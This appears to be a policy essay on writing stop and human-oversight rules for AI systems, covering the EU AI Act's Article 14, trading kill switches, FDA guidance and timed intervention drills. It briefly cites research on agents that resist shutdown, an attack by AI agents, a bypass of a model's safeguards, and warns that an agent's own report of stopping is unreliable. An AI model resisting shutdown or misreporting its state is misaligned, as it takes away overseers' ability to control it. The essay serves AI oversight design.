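In 1992 the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished precise rules from open standards by when someone works out the details. With a rule, the authority does this before anyone acts. With a standard, such as "effective oversight", companies have to predict what it requires, and a court or regulator later decides whether they were right. A precise rule takes more work to write but less to follow and apply.

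Whether a precise rule or a standard is cheaper overall depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a precise rule on reviewing loan refusals would cost a regulator €3 million to write. If the regulator issues a standard instead, and 2,000 lenders each pay €5,000 for advice on what it means, the total is €10 million, so the rule is cheaper. For ten makers of surgical robots, each with a different design, advice might cost €50,000 a company, or €500,000 in total, so a €3 million rule would be wasteful. These figures are invented and leave out the harm from mistakes, which can matter more than legal fees.

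Small companies find performance standards especially hard to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* notes that a company can easily understand a rule that requires a certain component, but may have to guess which technology will meet a performance standard. Some regulations therefore set a neutral requirement and add examples of technology that satisfies it. This helps, although an inspector may come to treat the examples as the only acceptable designs.

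Whether a rule is precise is a separate question from whether it is neutral about technology. A rule that sets a maximum stopping distance for vehicles is precise, yet it allows any kind of brake. A rule can also name a technology and still be vague, as in "Humanoid robots must have a suitable emergency stop." Critics who object to vague rules are therefore not always objecting to technology-neutral ones.

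### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, is one of the best-known open standards for human oversight. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same standard applies to a drone and a ship's missile defences, though the directive does not cover some weapons, such as mines.

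The flexible wording allows for defences that must act faster than a person can approve each shot. Suppose a ship detects a missile 6 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The crew has 20 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrived together, an operator required to approve every shot would have two seconds for each, which could leave the ship undefended. Under the directive, people can exercise judgement by deciding when to switch the defences on and what they may fire at.

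Critics object that the phrase allows very different designs. Two engineers could both call the level of judgement appropriate, even if one designed a drone that needs a person's approval before every strike and the other designed one that picks its own targets within an area. The directive does not set a minimum level or require a person to approve each strike.

Its more specific provisions are more useful to an engineer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A tester can check whether a weapon stays inside its area, but has no comparable test for "appropriate". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

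The word "appropriate" gives much less protection when the organisation that has to comply also decides what it means. The Defense Department wrote the directive, decides what is appropriate and can change the text without a vote in Congress. Under Article 14, a provider first judges what is "appropriate and proportionate", but a public authority can disagree and a court can review the dispute.

### Risks that appear after the sale

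Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, who also criticise Article 14's approach to agents, argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act is built around separate models and systems whose risks someone can identify in advance. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and identifies the riskiest general-purpose models largely by the computing power used to train them. But an agent's risks depend more on where it works, which tools it can reach and what its user allows it to do.

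Suppose a company buys an agent to manage meeting rooms. Six months later, an employee connects it to the personnel database so it can plan around people's holidays. The model and the agent's software haven't changed, but the agent can now read medical notes and disciplinary records.

More neutral wording would not solve this problem, because the Act's definition of an AI system is already neutral and covers the agent. The agent's classification depends on the purpose its provider intended, but the new risk came from a permission the customer granted later. A rule requiring a check whenever someone gives an agent access to sensitive records would catch the change. Such a rule would also be neutral, since it would apply to any agent, but it would work because it ties the duty to the permission.

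If the employee used the agent to rank staff for promotion, the company would probably take on a provider's duties, because it would have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one. Using the agent to plan around holidays would be less likely to trigger those duties, even though the agent would have the same access.

The company that runs the database may have no duties under the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt observe that firms whose tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers, and that the Act relies mainly on contracts to make them share information. They also consider two American state laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which base the strictest duties on the size of the developer. This avoids classifying each system, but the strictest duties then don't cover a powerful agent from a small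 company. They suggest looking instead at the tools and permissions around an agent, and at the contract, liability and financial laws that already govern them.

### When to name the technology

A rule should name a technology when the harm comes from a particular feature of it and many companies need the same answer. For example, a chatbot law is a reasonable way to address children's long conversations with companion chatbots. Such a rule will become outdated, so legislators should set a date to review it when they pass it.

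A technology-neutral rule about the result is better when different designs can achieve that result and an inspector can measure it. Braking is the clearest case. Human review can be another if the inspector tests it with deliberate errors.

Open standards are best for a small number of very different products, provided that a competent authority examines each one before it can do serious harm. Bennett Moses argues that expert agencies can update detailed rules faster than a legislature, and that judges can help by interpreting laws according to their purpose. Agencies and judges both need time and expertise to do this. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that a German draft law proposed 100 full-time posts for the national authority that will enforce the AI Act. National authorities will also run a help desk for companies and schemes for testing new systems. If so few people have to decide what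 "appropriate" means for every kind of high-risk system, providers will mostly decide for themselves.

Koops recommends combining the approaches by putting a general duty in the law and concrete rules beneath it, which the authorities review periodically. For a stop duty, the law could require a safe halt, and a regulation could set how long a balancing robot may take to reach one. When robots learn to kneel faster, the regulator could shorten the limit without reopening the law. Someone still has to notice that the robots have improved, and the arrangement gives the regulator more power than some legislators will want to hand over.

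## How can an oversight rule be written to fit any architecture?

EU law requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch. The rule defines the switch by which orders the firm can cancel, so it doesn't require a button or any particular software. Under American guidance on medical software, the test is whether a doctor has the information and time to check a recommendation. Both approaches could help in writing rules for products that haven't been designed yet.

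### Cancelling orders by any means

Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality".

The European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) *Kill functionality* (2017) allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures suited to its systems instead of one button that cancels everything. A single decision must still lead to the immediate withdrawal of all the firm's orders or any subset of them. A firm with four trading systems could therefore have four switches and a procedure for operating them together.

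A firm can cancel some orders and leave others only if it knows where each one came from, so Article 12 also requires it to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Anthropic had no comparable record of its users' nationality in June 2026.

In February, ESMA (2026) issued a non-binding briefing for supervisors, reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Under the briefing, trading is algorithmic if a computer sets an order's price, quantity or timing, even when a trader approves the order before it goes out, so adding a person does not take a firm outside the EU's algorithmic trading rules. In California, by contrast, a qualified reviewer can take a decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

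The kill function also makes an assumption about the kind of system it controls. It works because every trading system, whatever its design, produces orders that a venue can cancel until they execute, but it cannot undo a completed trade. The regulation allows up to five seconds for a real-time alert. If a faulty algorithm sends 200 orders a second and half of them execute at once, the firm could make 500 unwanted trades in that time.

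The regulation therefore also requires controls that work without a person. The firm's systems must block orders above a set value. After a set number of repeated executions, they must disable a strategy until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions and have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. If a technical fault stops the firm from cancelling its orders, the trading venue can cancel them at the firm's request, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017).

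### A doctor with time to check

In the United States, software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. One is that the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on it. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets the criteria.

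The current text, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), makes time an explicit condition. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But the program stays under FDA oversight if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

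If software fails the criterion, the FDA regulates it as a medical device rather than banning it, so patients' safety no longer depends mainly on a hurried doctor noticing a mistake. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has no such alternative for systems that are too fast for a person to oversee.

The guidance also covers what the doctor needs to see, including how the developer tested the algorithm and whether any of the patient's data are missing. It recommends putting the most relevant information first to avoid overloading the doctor, and notes that some developers may need to test their design with users.

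The time condition is still vague. Commenting on a version published three weeks earlier, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) observed that the FDA had not settled when a decision is "time critical". The current text relies on examples, which treat a 24-hour prediction as time critical but not a prediction of survival 90 days after a lung transplant. A developer whose program predicts a week ahead has to guess whether it counts as time critical.

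### Eight questions for the drafter

Together, the trading rules answer eight questions that any oversight rule should answer. The last column applies the same questions to the recruitment agent.

| Question | Trading rules | Recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What harm should the rule prevent? | Disorderly trading | Wrongful rejections |
| What effect must the overseer be able to produce? | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Hold any or all unsent rejections |
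| How much time is there? | "Immediately", with alerts within five seconds | Until five o'clock, when the day's rejections go out |
| Which copies and connected systems does it cover? | Orders at every venue, including clients' orders | Sub-agents, triggers and scheduled emails |
| Who can act? | The firm, or the venue if the firm cannot | The hiring manager, or an administrator if she is away |
| What is the safe state? | A shutdown that does not disrupt the market | No half-made bookings, and a person in charge of every open file |
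| What happens if nobody can intervene in time? | Automatic limits block the order or disable the strategy | A daily limit on emails |
| What evidence shows that it works? | Yearly tests | Drills with planted errors |

A drafter has to identify the harm first because the other answers depend on it. If the harm is wrongful rejections, the drafter will ask for a way to hold emails. Starting with "the manager must be able to stop the agent" will probably lead to an off switch instead, which would leave three interviewers waiting for an applicant nobody has invited.

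Writing a rule around the harm can also change who has the duty. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that Hugging Face detected and stopped an attack by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. The target was the party best able to act, and a rule addressed only to developers would not cover it.

A rule should also name a person whose job is to intervene, because permission to act is not enough. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man was trapped at the bottom of an escalator and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes and nobody pressed the stop button, although anyone could have.

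Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, the legal authority to act was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and social harms, while the technical means were mostly missing for physical harms and agents. Two language models coded the incidents, and a database of harms will contain few cases in which a stop prevented the harm altogether. Still, the pattern is a good reason to specify both the technical means of oversight and who has the legal authority to use them.

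Of the 40 AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, only seven contain binding stop requirements, and none fully covers coordination, what must be preserved, or when the system may restart. Anthropic restored its two suspended models in stages after training a filter to block a known way around their safeguards, but no law had made the filter a condition of restarting them. The two redrafts below therefore include a rule on restarting.

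### The "stop" clause of Article 14

The text below would replace Article 14(4)(e), which requires that an overseer be able to intervene in a system or halt it in a safe state.

**Illustration only: Article 14(4)(e), redrafted**

> (e) to bring the system to a safe state, by any technical means, so as to prevent or limit the harms that the provider has identified under Article 9. For this purpose:
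>
> 1. One decision by the overseer shall stop the system from starting new actions and cancel its pending actions as far as possible. The overseer shall be able to limit the decision to one task, user or function.
> 2. The provider shall state the shortest time in which an error could cause each harm. Detecting the error, deciding and acting shall together take less than that time.
> 3. The decision shall reach every copy of the system under the provider's or deployer's control, and everything that can act on the system's authority, including sub-agents, triggers and scheduled jobs. It shall take effect regardless of what the model does.
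> 4. The provider shall name who can carry out each part of the decision. The deployer shall be able to stop its own use without the provider's consent.
> 5. The provider shall specify a safe state for each intended use, including what the system does if it loses power or its connection.
> 6. Where no person can act within the time in point 2, an automatic stop or limits that the system cannot change shall prevent the harm. Where neither can prevent it, the provider shall not offer the system for that use.
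> 7. The provider and the deployer shall test these abilities before first use, every year, and after any change that could affect them. They shall keep the results.
> 8. After a stop, only a person named by the deployer may restart the system, after recording why it is safe to do so.

Article 9 covers risk management, so the provider will already have a list of harms. The second half of point 4 follows the briefing in which ESMA expects trading firms to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. The last sentence of point 3 is based on Perez's review of research on agents that resist shutdown. Nobody can yet guarantee that a capable agent will stop when told to, so the controls have to work from outside it.

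Point 6 changes policy as well as wording. It counts hard limits as oversight, though it is uncertain whether the current article does, and it bans uses in which neither people nor automatic controls can prevent the harm. Legislators who dislike that result should change point 6 openly instead of relying on the words "as appropriate and proportionate", which would still govern the whole paragraph.

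The table assumes that each product has a high-risk use. The clause would bind the robot's maker only if the Commission copied it into machinery law, because Article 14 no longer applies directly to machines.

| Product | What the redraft would require | Where it still fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat product that ranks job applicants | The employer can stop using it at once and set aside rankings it has not acted on | A manager may already have rejected someone because of a wrong ranking |
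| Scoring API | The bank can hold unsent refusals and pass new applications to its staff | A wrong score of 540 looks like any other 540, so nobody may think to hold the refusal |
| Agent | One decision blocks new calls, stops sub-agents and cancels scheduled jobs | It cannot recall an email, and may not reach a helper run by another company |
| Open-weight model in a bank's own system | The bank can stop every copy it runs | It does not reach people who run the model privately, and criminals will ignore it |
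| Humanoid robot | The robot kneels or takes another tested position, even without a connection | Its owner may give it a task for which nobody has identified a safe state |

### The abilities in the AI Kill Switch Act

The redraft specifies results instead of the House bill's four abilities, such as the ability to stop inference. Its time limits are placeholders, and Congress or CISA would need evidence to set real ones.

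**Illustration only: the bill's list of abilities, redrafted**

> (A) Maintain, for each covered technology, including one that the entity uses only internally, the ability to:
>
> (i) prevent the technology from contributing further to a covered incident, on every copy the entity runs or can control, whether or not the technology cooperates;
>
> (ii) apply that measure to one account, user, pattern of use, capability or version, or to all of them;
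>
> (iii) complete the measure within one hour of a decision or order, or within a shorter time the Secretary sets for a particular use;
>
> (iv) cancel the technology's pending actions as far as possible, and list those that remain;
>
> (v) warn connected systems before cutting them off, and move any operation that would be dangerous without the technology to a backup, an earlier version or another safe state;
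>
> (vi) for copies outside its control, notify every operator it knows of and give the Secretary information that would help recognise the copies;
>
> (vii) demonstrate these abilities to an independent tester at least twice a year; and
>
> (viii) keep the technology stopped until the entity or, after an order, the Secretary has recorded why it is safe to resume.

Item (v) would require something the bill only asks the Secretary to consider. It also has a drawback, because an attack may continue during the time a warning takes. The Secretary could set a shorter limit for hacking than for writing essays.

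Item (vii) requires the switch to be tested before an emergency, as California's advisers recommend. The bill before the US House of Representatives relies more on guidance. It would give CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but the binding rule is due within 90 days, so companies might have to build the switch three months before the standards are published.

| Product | What the redraft would require | Where it still fails |
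|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat product | The company can block one dangerous use within an hour and leave the rest running | The backup version may have the same fault |
| Scoring API built on a large model | The model's developer warns the scoring company and moves it to an earlier version | The earlier version may score people differently, so the lender's threshold of 600 may no longer make sense |
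| Agent | The company can stop the agents it hosts and list their unfinished actions | A fast agent can do its damage well within the hour |
| Open-weight model | The developer can stop its own copies and notify the hosts it knows | Modified, stolen and offline copies may keep running |
| Humanoid robot using a hosted model | The developer warns the robots, which finish their step and then stand or kneel | The robot's maker designs that response, and the bill probably does not cover the maker |

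The new list of abilities does not change which companies the bill covers, so a small firm with a dangerous agent would still have no duties under the bill. To cover such a firm, Congress would have to change the definition of a covered entity, including its $500 million revenue condition.

### Testing whether the overseer can do it

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor records whether the system has a stop button and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and override the outputs they should.

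A checklist is cheap, but a system can pass it even if nobody can oversee it in practice. An experiment gives better evidence but needs people trained in psychology or user research. Its results may not apply in another workplace, and it may need repeating after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

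Relying on the checklist alone could miss some of the worst cases, since a manager who approves every decision without reading it still leaves a clear record. It would be safer to require an experiment wherever the possible harm is serious, even if the checklist results look good.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the architecture of oversight (the people, tools and organisation) from its process (the monitoring and intervening itself). This distinction helps in deciding what each method should test, because an inspector can check much of the architecture on paper but has to see the process happen.

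Checks done on paper can still reveal real faults. Gaube and colleagues tried a template for documenting both parts on cases from hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

For the process, an inspector could use a timed intervention drill, similar to a fire drill:

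1. The tester plants a realistic error in a copy of the system, without telling the overseer when.
2. The clock starts when the error occurs, not when the overseer notices it.
3. The tester records when the overseer notices the error, decides what to do and completes the intervention.
4. The tester checks what has actually stopped, including sub-agents and queued emails.
5. The tester repeats the drill at night, at busy times and with the supplier out of reach.

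The fourth step matters because an agent's report that it has stopped is weak evidence. Zhu and Cai want evidence that is independent of the model's own account, and they warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

An average response time can hide failures. Suppose the recruitment agent makes an error at two o'clock and sends its rejections at five, so the manager has three hours to stop them. In nine of ten drills she stops them after 40 minutes, but in the tenth she takes four hours and the rejections go out. Her average is still one hour, well within the limit. The rule should therefore be based on how often the overseer acts in time.

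It takes many drills to show that failures are rare. If an arrangement fails with probability *p* each time and the drills are independent, the chance that it passes *n* drills in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

An arrangement that fails 14 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 20 drills in a row. An inspector who sees 20 successes therefore cannot confidently rule out a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more with the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row.

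The drills should also include abnormal loads. Each year, trading firms must test that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. The test must not affect live trading. Firms must also test that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. Twice the recent peak might not be enough for a driverless fleet, since a power cut can make all the cars send help requests at the same time.

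ESMA's briefing suggests retesting when a firm changes its kill-switch logic, replaces a supplier or retrains a machine-learning component. It also warns that small changes can add up to a material one. The provider of a hosted model that changes every few weeks could run automated checks on the stop mechanism at each update and repeat the drills with people less often.

### Cost, vagueness and the power of standards bodies

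At ten minutes each, 299 drills take about 50 hours. That is little staff time for a bank but a lot for a shop that has bought a recruitment agent to fill two jobs. Langer and colleagues worry that uncertainty about compliance will discourage small businesses from using AI at all.

Employers can share much of the testing. A provider that sells the same agent to 500 employers can test once whether a stop reaches every sub-agent. If that takes 50 hours, it comes to six minutes per employer. Each employer has to test only its own overseers. Twenty drills would take a little over three hours, and an employer that makes few decisions could do fewer. Sharing works only if employers use the agent in much the same way. An employer that connects it to a new database needs to test that connection.

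Critics could also say that the redrafts only move the vagueness to new terms. "Safe state" is still open to argument, and a provider could overstate the time to harm to make compliance easier. For example, it could claim that a wrong loan refusal does no harm for 30 days because the bank can reopen the file, even though an applicant like Ana, who needs her deposit by Friday, would be harmed sooner.

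An authority could publish default times for common uses and require evidence from any provider that wants a longer one. For loan refusals, the default could run until the letter reaches the applicant. The law should also state what the overseer must be able to achieve. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system would alone. A stop duty needs the first two, but the third would be an unreasonable test for an emergency button.

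Writing the answers down before a product goes on sale also makes poor oversight harder to excuse later. Langer and colleagues point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend it in hindsight as the best possible. A provider that has promised to stop an agent within ten minutes cannot easily argue after an accident that two hours was good enough.

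Current compliance tools give companies limited help with this kind of evidence. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) finds that many online tools for checking a company's duties under the Act stop where compliance requires detailed evidence, such as how the company has designed human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes further by matching the Act's requirements to methods of checking them. But one of its methods for Article 14 is to assess whether operators can supervise the system "and intervene when necessary", which leaves the tester to decide how quickly and reliably operators must be able to intervene.

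The objection about standards bodies is the most serious of the three. If the law requires "a safe state" and a standard defines what is safe, the people who write the standard decide much of what the law requires. This is acceptable for technical questions, such as how to measure the time a robot takes to kneel, but much less so for deciding how many applicants a lender may wrongly refuse. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, which no system can satisfy all at once, so choosing one is a political decision.

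The law should specify the harm, the required effect and the acceptable rate of failure, and leave the measurement methods to standards. Where legislators cannot set a figure, they can give the task to a public authority. ESMA, for example, drafted the trading rules, consulted the public, analysed the costs and benefits and took advice from a group representing those affected. The Commission then adopted the text as binding law. This process is slower than referring to an industry standard, and firms can still lobby the authority, but the public can see who made the decision.

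### One duty, with annexes for different products

The law could apply Koops's combination of a general duty and concrete rules by requiring providers to answer the eight questions and including annexes that answer them for common products. A provider that followed the right annex would be presumed to comply. If no annex fitted its product, a provider would answer the questions itself and defend its answers to an inspector. The duty would then cover new products from the start, and the maker of an ordinary chat product would not need a lawyer to interpret "safe state".

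An annex for chat products could be a page long. One for scoring services could require a hold on refusals, a screen for the bank's staff and yearly drills. An annex for agents could list the actions that must wait for approval, and one for balancing robots could limit how long they take to kneel. An annex for open-weight models would apply most of the developer's duties before release and make whoever runs each copy responsible for stopping it.

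Annexes can conflict when a product fits more than one. Suppose a hosted agent controls a humanoid robot. The agent annex requires the agent to block new actions at once, while the robot annex allows the robot three seconds to kneel. If the agent annex prevailed, the robot would freeze or fall. The general duty should therefore state that a movement needed to reach the safe state is not a new action.

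Each annex could also begin by stating the condition that makes it necessary, as the FDA does with time-critical decisions. The robot annex would then apply to any machine that needs power to avoid causing harm, whether or not it has legs, and the agent annex would apply to any system that can act through other companies' software. A company could look up its product by name, then check the condition to confirm that the annex applies.

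Established companies may persuade the authority to write annexes that describe the products they already sell. The law should therefore let a provider depart from an annex if its drills show that another design prevents the harm at least as reliably. The authority should also review an annex after a serious incident, without waiting for the next periodic review.
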